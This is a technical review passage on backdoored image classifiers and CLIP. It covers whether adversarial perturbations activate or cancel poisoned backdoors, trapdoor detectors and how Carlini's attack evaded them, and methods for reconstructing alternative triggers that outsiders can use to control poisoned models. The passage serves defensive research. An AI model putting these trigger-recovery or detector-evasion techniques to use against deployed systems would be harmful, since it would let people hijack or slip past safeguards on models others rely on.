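Abad and colleagues found that adversarial examples rarely landed in the target class. They attacked backdoored ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255. For all four triggers (BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware), the errors spread over many classes, and the target class was among the least common. With WaNet, it received 1.03% of the images, about a tenth of an even share. Niu and colleagues, however, also tested WaNet on CIFAR-10 and found that when the target class changed, the class the adversarial examples favoured changed to match.

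When Abad and colleagues used PGD to target the backdoor's class with the same budget, the attack succeeded on 99% of images in the WaNet model. They explain that untargeted attacks reach that class less often because they cross the nearest boundary, which for most images leads to a different class. They warn that a histogram with no peak at the target class is therefore not evidence that a model is clean.

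PGD does not stop at the first boundary, however. It keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, and an image can pass through one wrong class and finish in another. The gradient gives a more exact account. Write $z_j$ for the score the network gives class $j$ and $p_j$ for the probability it computes from the scores. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $L=-\log p_y$, the gradient that PGD follows is

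$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x\,(z_j-z_y).$$

Each step of the attack pushes the image towards every wrong class, weighted by the probability the network already gives that class. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 2% for dog and 0.1% for airplane. The push towards airplane then starts with a twentieth of the weight, so airplane's score has to respond about 20 times as steeply to changes in the image to match the push towards dog. If the first step raises dog to 10%, dog's weight grows fivefold and the next step favours dog more.

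A class that gains a small lead early in the attack therefore extends it. A backdoor may create a very steep route to the target class that untargeted PGD never follows, because another class got ahead in the first step or two. In a slightly different network, the target class may get that early lead and end up with half of the adversarial examples. This would explain shares as far apart as 1% and 59% even if the backdoors are not very different.

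### Possible reasons for the conflict

Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that attraction is largely confined to datasets with few classes. Having more classes lowers the share each would get if adversarial examples were spread evenly, and it puts more wrong classes near each image. But Abad and colleagues found no attraction on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the number of classes cannot explain their disagreement with Niu and colleagues. The transformer counts do not follow the suggested pattern either. BPP's highest share on CIFAR-100 is double its share on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate, and the largest share in the table is on the dataset with 200 classes.

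The transformer study also suggests that PGD can exploit a trigger only if it is faint enough to fit within the perturbation budget. The CIFAR-100 results for BPP and Blend match this explanation well, since BPP mostly makes small changes to colour values, while a Blend trigger can exceed 8/255 over much of the image. SSBA matches it badly, because its trigger is also faint, yet almost no adversarial examples landed in the target class on CIFAR-100. WaNet is harder to judge. Its warp is hard for people to see but can change pixels beside a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, so a trigger's visibility to people is a poor guide to whether PGD can imitate it.

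BPP's high counts are also surprising because its training is meant to make the network ignore PGD perturbations aimed at the target class. If the downloaded models went through that training, it did not stop PGD examples from landing in the target class.

The models also started from different weights. Abad and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. Pretrained features already separate animals from vehicles, so fine-tuning might teach a network to respond to the trigger without changing its decision boundaries near ordinary images. Small networks like those Niu and colleagues used are usually trained from random weights. They learn the boundaries and the trigger response together, which could leave the target class closer to all the other classes.

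This explanation is plausible, but no one has trained matched networks both ways and compared them. It is probably incomplete. The transformers were probably pretrained, since they reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which vision transformers rarely do without pretraining, but the WaNet transformers with poisoning rates of 5% and 10% still classified more than a third of their adversarial examples as the target class.

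Architecture could also matter, even between two networks called ResNet-18. The standard ImageNet version shrinks its input 32-fold along each side, which reduces a CIFAR-10 image to a single spatial position by the last layers. Versions adapted for CIFAR-10 keep more spatial detail. This difference may explain why Abad and colleagues' network reached only 79% accuracy, compared with about 94% for the backdoored networks of Niu and colleagues. A less accurate network tends to give other classes scores just below the correct class's, and by the gradient formula, an attack initially pushes the image toward those classes.

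The strength of the backdoor differed too. The trigger worked on 99.5% of images in Niu and colleagues' WaNet model and on 60.3% in Abad and colleagues' model. A weaker backdoor might well lead fewer adversarial examples to land in the target class, and for transformers with WaNet on CIFAR-10, the number that land there rises with the poisoning rate. But Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger worked on 97.3% of images, and that model also showed no preference for the target class.

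The number of attack steps might explain why the studies' results differ, but its effect is hard to assess. Karayalçin and colleagues used five steps, Hong and colleagues ten, and Abad and colleagues 20. If extra steps only gave PGD more time to find the backdoor, the study with 20 steps should have seen the most attraction to the target class, but it saw the least. Extra steps might instead move images into the target class and then on into another class. Recording the predicted class after every step would show whether this happens, and it would take almost no extra effort.

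Finally, some of the disagreement could come from how often clean models wrongly predict class 0. Abad and colleagues and Karayalçin and colleagues always used it as the target, and neither study gives a histogram for clean models of the same design. If 1% of the errors in clean networks like those of Abad and colleagues are airplane predictions, the 1.03% in the WaNet model means that the backdoor had no effect. If the clean share is 10%, the backdoor made these errors less common. For the CIFAR-10 transformers, a clean share of 17% would account for most of the apparent attraction to the target class.

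The data rule out some single-cause explanations, such as the number of classes, but they cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture because the two changed together, so the conflict remains unresolved. Attraction clearly occurs in some poisoned networks but not all, and the experiment with ten different targets is hard to explain any other way. Nobody can yet predict from the trigger and the training recipe which networks will show it.

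### Images that already carry the trigger

An attack can also start from an image with the trigger, which the backdoored model already assigns to the target class. The perturbation then pushes the image out of that class, and the question is where it goes. Karayalçin and colleagues ran 15 steps of PGD from such images. These are the shares of the 3,200 images that returned to their true class, for models with a 10% poisoning rate:

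| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.8% | 31.6% |
| Blend | 64.9% | 22.3% |
| WaNet | 60.0% | 25.9% |
| SSBA | 70.7% | 25.9% |
| BPP | 46.5% | 20.8% |
| Input-Aware | – | 21.4% |
| TrojanNN | 30.4% | 4.9% |

If adversarial examples were spread evenly over the other classes, 11% would land in the target class on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Every attack in the table is well above these rates. Ordinary images move to the target class much less consistently. The pattern for adversarial examples holds for both visible and faint triggers, including Blend on CIFAR-100, where almost no ordinary images moved to the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues cite earlier work that found a stronger form of this tendency in convolutional networks.

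The gradient formula suggests why. A picture of a cat with a white patch in the corner is still a picture of a cat, so the model may give cat the highest probability after the target class. If it does, cat has the most influence on the direction in which PGD moves the image away from the target class.

TrojanNN's low figures have a different cause. For the CIFAR-100 model, the main results of the same paper give 47.6%, but the count in the appendix works out to 4.9%. The two figures are consistent if the 47.6% covers only the images whose label PGD changed, which would be about 330 of the 3,200. If so, most images with the TrojanNN trigger stayed in the target class throughout the attack, and those that left it often returned to their true class.

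### Trapdoors

Defenders can also create this attraction on purpose. Shan, Wenger and colleagues proposed doing so as a defence against adversarial examples in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), four years before Mu and colleagues described the attraction as a side effect of backdoors. The defender poisons the training data to plant a backdoor, called a trapdoor, in their own model. Someone who later searches for an adversarial perturbation should find the trapdoor first, because it is an easy way to cause a wrong answer. The perturbed image then produces internal activations similar to those of a trapdoored image, so the defender can recognise it.

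*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) sets out the detection rule. The defender records a signature $S_\Delta$, the pattern of internal activations associated with the trapdoor $\Delta$. For each new input $x$, the detector takes the network's activations $e(x)$ and flags the input if

$$\cos\big(e(x),S_\Delta\big)>\phi.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The threshold $\phi$ sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms on ordinary images.

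A single trapdoor covers only attacks that target one class, so Shan and colleagues showed how to plant trapdoors for many classes in one model. They report that trapdoors have little effect on ordinary accuracy, that the detector works against a range of strong attacks, and that two existing methods for finding backdoors do not detect the trapdoors. They also prove that trapdoors influence the search for adversarial examples. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, calls the detection accuracy they showed near-perfect.

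This success does not settle the dispute over ordinary backdoors. The trapdoor detector uses activations, so it does not depend on how often untargeted errors land in a particular class. In a targeted attack, the adversary has already chosen the class, and detection depends on whether the perturbation reaches it through the trapdoor. The defender can also adjust a trapdoor until it attracts perturbations well, while a backdoor attacker has no reason to do that and some reason to avoid it.

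Shan and colleagues gave Carlini early access to their code, and he broke the basic version of the defence. With perturbations no larger than the original tests allowed, he reduced the detector's true positive rate, the share of adversarial examples it catches, to 0%. Its AUC fell to 0.02. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so guessing scores 0.5. At 0.02, the detector rated the ordinary input as more suspicious in 98% of such pairs.

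A trapdoor detects only attacks that use the shortcut it creates, as ordinary PGD tends to do because it follows the gradient. An attacker who knows about the detector can instead search for a perturbation that changes the model's prediction while keeping the activations away from the trapdoor's signature. The trapdoor adds an easy way to cause a misclassification but does not remove the ways that already existed.

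Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and checking more layers of the network, which mitigated Carlini's attack. They acknowledged that attacks designed around trapdoors weaken the defence, and presented their countermeasures as preliminary. The 2021 paper then tested a version of the detector that ignores a random sample of neurons, using targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. These adversarial examples also evaded detection, which Shan and colleagues confirmed.

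## What adversarial perturbations do inside a backdoored network

An adversarial example can end up in the backdoor's target class because the perturbation activated the backdoor, or for an unrelated reason, such as the resemblance between ships and airplanes. Counting how many adversarial examples end up in each class doesn't distinguish these causes. That requires examining the network's internal activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce as it computes an answer.

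### Similar features

Niu and colleagues compared activations at the last convolutional layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores. For each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images they took three versions: an adversarial example made against the backdoored network, an adversarial example made against a clean network, and a copy with the trigger. They measured how far the first version lay from each of the other two, and repeated the comparison on German traffic signs:

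| Attack | CIFAR-10, distance to triggered image | CIFAR-10, distance to clean network's adversarial example | Signs, distance to triggered image | Signs, distance to clean network's adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.97 | 2.09 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| SIG | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Blend | 0.82 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Input-Aware | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| WaNet | 0.90 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 1.84 |

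The triggered image was closer in every case, by a factor of two to three on CIFAR-10. But the two adversarial examples came from attacks on different networks and often ended in different classes, so one would expect them to be far apart anyway. An earlier version of the work, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, used a better yardstick, measuring both adversarial examples from the triggered image. With WaNet, the clean network's adversarial example was 48.13 away and the backdoored network's 15.85. With Blend the distances were 124.22 and 75.09. (The units depend on the network, so only the ratios mean anything.)

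The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The last convolutional layer feeds directly into the class scores, so images that the network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features there, whatever the reason. Niu and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the features does place adversarial examples, triggered images and genuine target-class images together. Comparing the adversarial examples with ordinary photographs of airplanes would settle the matter. If they are no closer to triggered images than to those photographs, their features show only that the network classified them as airplanes. Niu and colleagues speculate that an attack on a backdoored network tends to activate the backdoor neurons, but the distances they report are only consistent with that idea and do not test it.

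Kuang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP*, found a similar resemblance in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Their adversarial images scored 16.04 with the captions the attacker tied to the trigger and 5.04 with unrelated captions. However, they made these perturbations with an extra loss term that pulls them towards the backdoor's features, which accounts for much of the resemblance.

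A test without that term is more informative. Fine-tuning the model on clean image-caption pairs lowered the ASR of a BadNets trigger from 96.51% to 66.41%, and adding ordinary adversarial perturbations to the images lowered it to 18.39%. This suggests some natural overlap between the perturbations and the trigger, though other strong distortions might also have lowered the ASR.

### The linear case

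Niu and colleagues' theorem about the overlap applies to logistic regression, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. It makes these assumptions:

- The clean images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are pixel values.
- The classifier separates the clean images perfectly, with a margin $\tau$ large enough that small changes in the weights do not alter its answers.
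- The attacker adds one fixed pattern $P$ to $n$ training images.
- The perturbation budget is small.

The overlap is easiest to explain in a linear model where $P$ is at right angles to the clean images' subspace. Training forms the model's weights by adding and subtracting multiples of the training images. Clean images have no component along $P$, so any weight in that direction comes from the $n$ poisoned images. More poisoned images or a stronger pattern make the target class's score respond more steeply to $P$. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ follows the gradient of the scores, which is a combination of the weights, so it also has a component along $P$.

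Write $\delta_P$ for that component, $K$ for the number of classes, $A=n|P|^2$ for the strength of the poisoning, and $B=\sqrt2K/(e^\tau+K)$ for a correction that shrinks as the margin grows. The theorem then states that

$$\frac{|\delta_P|}{|\delta|}\;\ge\;\frac{cA}{\sqrt{(cA)^2+(A+B)^2}},\qquad c=\sqrt2-1\approx 0.414.$$

Take 10 classes, a margin of 5 and $A=5$. Then $B=14.14/158.4\approx0.09$, the numerator is $0.414\times5=2.07$, and the bound is

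$$\frac{2.07}{\sqrt{2.07^2+5.09^2}}\approx0.377.$$

The component along the trigger is therefore at least 38% as long as the whole perturbation. The component along a random direction in the space of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values would typically be under 2% as long.

Stronger poisoning hardly raises the bound. As $A$ grows, $B$ stops mattering and the bound approaches $c/\sqrt{c^2+1}\approx0.383$. A perturbation that only just meets this limit points 67.5 degrees away from the trigger, with 85% of its squared length perpendicular to it. The theorem therefore guarantees a sizeable component along the trigger, which is weaker than Niu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger.

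The theorem also measures perturbations by their straight-line length, while PGD at 8/255 limits the change to each colour value separately. Suppose PGD moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, and the trigger is a 3 by 3 patch that raises its 27 values equally. The component along the trigger is then at most $\sqrt{27/3072}$, or 9%, of the perturbation's length, well below the theorem's 38%. Niu and colleagues found that adversarial examples favour the target class under both kinds of budget, so any resemblance to a patch trigger must arise inside the network rather than in the pixels.

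### The backdoor direction

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* looks for the resemblance layer by layer. A vision transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch of the image. The models in this study also keep a summary vector that gathers information from the patches, and they compute their answer from it. Each of the 12 layers updates these vectors by adding to them.

The backdoor direction is the average shift in activations that the trigger causes. If $x_i^l$ denotes the activations at layer $l$ for a clean image and $\tilde x_i^l$ those for the same image with the trigger, then over $N$ such pairs

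$$b^l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde x_i^l-x_i^l\right).$$

Karayalçin and colleagues computed it once for the summary vector alone and once for all the vectors together. The computation requires the trigger, so it is a research tool rather than a defence.

A trigger might shift activations in ways that don't affect the model's answer. The first test of whether the direction $b^l$ affects the answer is steering, which adds it to the activations of clean images or subtracts it from those of triggered images while the network is running. The test covered 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%, at the layer where the effect rose most sharply. Adding the direction to all the vectors sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, close to the 97.7% that the real triggers achieved. Subtracting it returned 53.8% of triggered images to their true class, compared with 2.1% without steering. Changing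 only the summary vector had less effect, sending 67.6% of clean images to the target class and returning 21.3% of triggered images to their true class.

The second test, weight orthogonalization, edits the model permanently. With $\hat b$ as the backdoor direction scaled to length 1, every matrix $W$ that writes into the vectors becomes

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat b\,\hat b^{\top}W.$$

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that points along $\hat b$, so after the edit no layer can produce output in that direction. Average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while average clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only Blend on CIFAR-100 remained effective, with an ASR of 53.9% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

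The loss of accuracy is small overall but larger in the target class, which supplies only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the WaNet model recognised 75% of genuine target-class images before the edit and 14% after. The TrojanNN model went from 90% to 0%. In these models, the direction apparently contains much of what the network uses to recognise the target class, along with its response to the trigger.

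In the last layers, an adversarial perturbation may align with the backdoor direction just because the image has changed class. A match in the middle layers, before the prediction is fixed, is better evidence that the perturbation works through the backdoor.

### Following a perturbation through the layers

To look for such a match, Karayalçin and colleagues took the difference between each adversarial example's summary vector and that of the original image, and computed its cosine with the backdoor direction at every layer. A negative cosine means that the perturbation and the trigger shift the summary vector in opposite directions. These are the average cosines for three CIFAR-100 models with a poisoning rate of 10%. The first figure in each cell is for images that landed in the target class, the second for all the others:

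| Layer | BadNets | WaNet | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.08 / −0.10 | −0.02 / −0.14 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.08 / −0.26 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.68 / −0.13 | 0.80 / 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.70 / −0.15 | 0.83 / 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 / −0.02 | 0.65 / −0.10 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| 11 | 0.29 / −0.02 | 0.73 / −0.06 | 0.87 / 0.12 |

For WaNet and BPP, the images that reach the target class separate sharply from the rest at layer 6 and stay separate. PGD used no information about either trigger, but its perturbations had much the same effect inside the network as the triggers. For BadNets, the two groups of images are indistinguishable until the last few layers, and even there the perturbations' effect only weakly matches the trigger's. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of that match to the change of class.

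This fits their view that PGD can imitate only faint triggers. But the middle-layer figures for BadNets are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they cover only the summary vector. In the steering experiments, changing the summary vector had no effect in the early layers and then began to work within two or three layers. This happened earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for triggers with a fixed pattern. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect a faint, spread-out trigger in each patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern looks different in each part of the image and takes more layers to assemble. If the BadNets signal has not yet reached the summary vector at layer 6, the cosine there would be near zero whether or not PGD had set off the backdoor.

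The late layers are therefore the ones to check. In a BadNets model on CIFAR-10, the average cosine at layer 10 was about −0.8 when PGD pushed triggered images out of the target class, so the summary vector clearly carried the backdoor signal by then. When PGD pushed ordinary images into the target class, the cosine at the same layer was 0.30. These perturbations seem to have reached the class mostly in other ways, which supports the view that the patch is too large to imitate.

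Those other routes may still depend partly on the poisoning, since more adversarial examples reached the target class on CIFAR-100 as the BadNets poisoning rate rose. One untested explanation is that poisoning enlarged the target class's region in the last layers without giving PGD a way to imitate the patch.

A faint trigger doesn't guarantee that PGD will find the backdoor either. SSBA's faint trigger worked on about 99% of images in two Tiny-ImageNet models, one with a 10% poisoning rate and one with 5%. Among adversarial examples that landed in the target class, the cosine at layer 8 was 0.80 in the 10% model and 0.36 in the 5% model. The 10% model was also the one where more than two thirds of all adversarial examples landed in the target class. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, SSBA's cosine at layer 8 was about −0.3 whether or not the image reached the target class, so PGD was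 not using the backdoor's middle-layer pathway.

A WaNet-backdoored model trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate classified more than a third of adversarial examples as the target class, airplane. But their average cosine similarity at layer 8 was only 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.51. This wide spread suggests that some examples activated the backdoor while others were ordinary misclassifications. If so, the number of examples classified as airplane overstates how often PGD activates this model's backdoor.

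### Attacking images that carry the trigger

The experiment also works in reverse, with an attack that starts from an image with the trigger, which the backdoored network already assigns to the target class, and moves it out of that class. Yin, Wang and colleagues did this in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They used six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor (BadNets, Blend, SIG, WaNet, TrojanNN or Input-Aware) and a poisoning rate of 10%, and counted the PGD steps needed to change the predicted class.

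Under all six backdoor attacks, changing the model's prediction took more adversarial steps for triggered images than for clean ones. The gap was larger for Input-Aware, TrojanNN and WaNet than for BadNets and Blend. When the prediction changed, at least 40% of the triggered images returned to their true class. Many triggered images also did so in the vision transformers.

Yin and colleagues attribute the extra steps to the strong link that training creates between the trigger and the target class. The network classifies poisoned images with great confidence, and their gradients are small. Small gradients alone would not slow PGD down, since it uses only their sign. PGD must need more steps because the target class starts with a large lead over every other class, or because each step reduces that lead only slightly. Yin and colleagues used a fixed step of 1/255, so no colour value can move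 by more than $k/255$ in $k$ steps, and the number of steps roughly measures the image's margin.

As for the return to the true class, they suggest that a successful perturbation makes the image "escape" the backdoor neurons, so that the network responds to the rest of the picture. The transformer cosines support the first half of this. At layer 10 of the CIFAR-10 models with a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images that returned to their true class had these average cosines with the backdoor direction:

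| BadNets | Blend | WaNet | SSBA | BPP | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.81 |

The perturbation reverses the trigger's internal effect almost exactly, even for BadNets, where a budget of 8/255 leaves the white patch plainly visible. PGD can therefore cancel a backdoor even when it cannot activate it. The likely reason is that PGD can move an ordinary image into the target class in many ways, most of them easier than imitating a patch, whereas a triggered image is in that class only because of the backdoor, so any successful attack has to overcome it. Some of the late-layer match must again come from the change of class, and running the same attack on genuine target-class images would show how much.

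A perturbation can undo the trigger without returning the image to its true class. Triggered images that ended in some other class had cosines nearly as strongly negative, from −0.68 for WaNet to −0.93 for SSBA. The true class usually starts with a higher score than the other non-target classes, and because the attack measures its loss against the target class, nothing in that loss pushes the image out of the true class once it gets there. But another class with a score almost as high can overtake the true class, which happens more easily with 100 classes than with ten.

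For TrojanNN on CIFAR-100, by contrast, images that returned to their true class had an average cosine of −0.66 at the last layer, while the rest averaged only −0.19, with a very wide spread. This fits the earlier inference that most of these images never left the target class during the attack.

### Finding poisoned training images by counting steps

Yin and colleagues turned both observations into a defence for training on data that may be poisoned. The defender first trains a network on all the data, including any poisoned images, then attacks every training image with PGD and records the number of steps needed and the class the image ends up in. The defender suspects that images needing many steps are poisoned. To widen the gap in step counts between poisoned and clean images, the method multiplies each count by a factor that is larger when the image's gradient is small.

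No fixed threshold works, because step counts differ between attacks and some poisoned images flip quickly. The defender also doesn't know how many images the attacker altered. So the method ranks all the images, treats the top 20% as poisoned, and relabels each of these with the class the network gave its adversarial example. It then retrains the network and checks its accuracy. If the suspects include many clean images, their new labels are wrong and accuracy drops early in training. The defender lowers the share to 18%, then 16%, and so on, and stops at the largest share that leaves accuracy stable. Lowering the share further would leave poisoned images in the data, and the defender would not notice because they cannot measure the ASR.

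Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, the ranking caught 98.35% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean ones. With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, it would miss about 80 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 600 clean ones. An older method, which selects images with unusually low loss early in training, caught 90.90% and wrongly flagged 1.08%. After retraining, the average ASR over all six attacks fell from 99.73% to 0.33%, and accuracy fell from 87.02% to 85.31%.

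Most of that success comes from finding the poisoned images rather than from relabelling them well. When Yin and colleagues gave the suspected images random labels, the ASR was still only 1.26%, though accuracy was 1.75 percentage points lower than with the adversarial labels. The modest advantage of adversarial labels is what one would expect if a good share of them are correct.

The relabelling is only correct if a poisoned image has the wrong label to begin with. In a clean-label attack the original labels are right, so any new label is an error. Yin and colleagues report good results against SIG, normally a clean-label attack, with accuracy falling only from 85.75% to 83.90%. But at a poisoning rate of 10%, relabelling every poisoned image of a clean-label attack would leave the network with almost no examples of the target class and lower its accuracy by about ten points, so they probably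 used a version of SIG that changes the labels.

More of the backdoor also survives the defence when the poisoning rate is 1%. Yin and colleagues say this is because so few poisoned images affect the network less, which makes them harder to tell from clean ones.

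## Other inputs that set off the same backdoor

An alternative trigger is a pattern that differs from the attacker's trigger but activates the same backdoor. PGD activated the WaNet and BPP backdoors in some vision transformers without any information about their triggers, so people other than the attacker may be able to exploit a backdoor. Training on poisoned images makes the network respond to one trigger, but nothing in the data trains it to ignore similar patterns, so it may learn a loose rule, such as "a patch of saturated red means airplane", that many patterns satisfy. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) treated the triggers that work on a backdoored model as a distribution and tried to capture it with a generative model.

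### Triggers from a smoothed classifier

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, asked whether someone who has the model, but not the trigger or the training data, could control it. A triggered image is an adversarial example with a large perturbation, so an adversarial attack on the model might reveal the trigger. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly don't, because the gradients are noisy and the perturbations look like random noise. Networks that resist small perturbations have cleaner gradients, and large perturbations against them contain recognisable features of the wrong class.

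Sun and colleagues therefore made the classifier more robust without retraining it. Their method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a separate denoising network $D$, classifies the result, and returns the class that comes up most often over many draws of noise:

$$f_{\text{smooth}}(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(D(x+\delta))=c\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They then ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD, with a large perturbation budget, on the smoothed classifier. When the classifier was poisoned, the perturbed images developed dense patches of colour, often in the trigger's colours. A person cropped one of these patches, or made a plain square in its colour, and pasted the result onto other images.

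The main tests used ImageNet photographs and classifiers with two or five classes. Besides BadNets, they covered two clean-label attacks, HTBA and CLBD:

| Backdoor | Classes | Original trigger | Alternative trigger | Random crop of a perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 20.4% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| HTBA | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| HTBA | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
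| CLBD | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 8.2% |
| CLBD | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The alternative triggers outperformed the originals in every case, though the comparison slightly overstates their advantage. For example, the 89.2% for BadNets is the best result among several patches, and the test sets had only 50 or 200 images.

Patches like these might fool any classifier, so Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on clean classifiers. No obvious patterns appeared at the smaller of their two budgets, and the patches made at the larger one caused few errors. They also gave the method to five people who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors. On models from the NIST backdoor-detection contest, these people's triggers fooled poisoned classifiers on 97% of images and clean ones on 6%. These results are good evidence that the weakness came from the poisoning.

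In the ImageNet experiments with BadNets and HTBA, the poisoning changed only the last layer of a pretrained network, which probably made alternative triggers easier to find. That layer can only reweight existing features, so it could hardly learn to detect one exact patch. However, the method also worked on contest models that other people had trained, with an average ASR of 98.8% in the easiest round and 82.2% in the hardest.

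The method is limited to patch triggers, and Sun and colleagues left out contest models whose trigger was an image filter. *GARD* (2026) shows that the type of perturbation used in the search matters. One backdoored model had a 16-by-16-pixel trigger in the bottom right corner. A 32-by-32-pixel patch, optimised in the centre of the image, raised the average probability of the backdoor's target class more than that of any other of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On a model with a different backdoor, the target class ranked 218th with a patch and first with a perturbation spread over the whole image.

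### The backdoor region

Abad and colleagues explain alternative triggers in terms of the network's features, the 512 numbers it computes just before the class scores. They propose that poisoning creates a backdoor region in this feature space, and that many different images have features inside it.

They assume that the trigger is robust, meaning that almost any small change to a triggered image leaves it in the target class. Attackers want this because a trigger may have to survive compression or resizing. It follows that near-copies of the trigger also activate the backdoor.

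For patterns that look nothing like the trigger, the argument turns to the last layer. Let $d$ be the backdoor direction scaled to length 1, and let $w_t$ be the weights that produce the target class's score. Split $w_t$ into a part along $d$ and a part $\hat w_t$ at right angles to it, so that $w_t=v_t d+\hat w_t$. If a perturbation shifts the features by $s$, the target's score changes by

$$w_t\cdot s = v_t\,(d\cdot s)+\hat w_t\cdot s.$$

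Abad and colleagues find that $v_t$ is large and positive, and they expect the second term to be small because the space has many dimensions. Any perturbation that moves the features along $d$ then raises the target's score, whatever it looks like. They reason that many perturbations must produce such a shift, since the network compresses thousands of colour values into 512 features.

This argument does not prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, although Abad and colleagues present it as a proof. Many images may share the shifted features without any being close to a given photograph. The argument also applies to clean networks, which have weights for "airplane" and a direction that raises that class's score. Their definition of the backdoor region also changes, from part of the feature space that the network assigns to the target class to all of that space. Under the later definition,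 every genuine airplane is in the backdoor region and every successful targeted attack has found an alternative trigger.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, give a condition that does guarantee that new triggers work. Take the average features of images with the original trigger, and suppose that the target class leads the runner-up there by $\gamma$. If no class score can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the lead shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit. The model therefore assigns every input to the target class if its features lie within

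$$\frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

of that average. A new pattern that keeps 95% of images within this distance has an ASR of at least 95%. With a lead of 10 and $L=1$, for example, the distance is 5.

Feng and colleagues say that poisoning does not always produce the tight cluster and wide lead this requires, and they choose their training trigger to produce both. On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 1%, that trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5%, and variants that never appeared in training averaged 97.1%. Random variants from the same family of patterns averaged 75.0%, and variants from outside the family averaged 10.1%, which is about chance. The model was therefore responding to something specific that the variants shared with the trigger.

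An attacker can also try to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. *BELT* (2023) calls this property exclusivity and treats it as something the attacker can adjust. Exclusivity is near 0 if altered copies of the trigger still work and near 1 if only the exact trigger does. High exclusivity would make the backdoor harder for outsiders to find, but the trigger would fail after slight damage.

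### A search guided by the backdoor direction

To find perturbations that use the backdoor, Abad and colleagues add a term to the usual targeted attack. Their feature-guided attack maximises

$$J(x)=-L(f(x),y_t)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle,$$

where $L$ is now the loss, $\varphi(x)$ stands for the image's features and $\beta$ is set to 1. The first term rewards classification as the target class $y_t$, and the second rewards features that point along the backdoor direction. The attack takes 200 steps with a budget of 32/255.

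An outsider doesn't have the trigger needed to compute the direction, so they would have to use Sun and colleagues' method. The guided attack also computes a separate perturbation for each image, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a single pattern that works on many images would be stronger evidence of a stable backdoor region.

These are the success rates on ResNet-18 before any repair, with the guided attack first and ordinary targeted PGD at the same budget second:

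| Dataset | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 99.9% | 99.5% / 99.7% | 100% / 100% | 92.4% / 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.3% / 98.4% | 94.2% / 95.5% | 98.7% / 99.2% | 80.0% / 82.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 89.5% / 93.2% | 97.5% / 98.1% | 96.3% / 96.4% | 63.4% / 68.8% |

PGD did at least as well in all twelve cases, so the guidance does not help an attacker reach the target class.

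Abad and colleagues then repaired the CIFAR-10 models with two existing defences. BAN fine-tunes the network while adding adversarial noise to its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a clean teacher network.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Guided attack after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Guided attack after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
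| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
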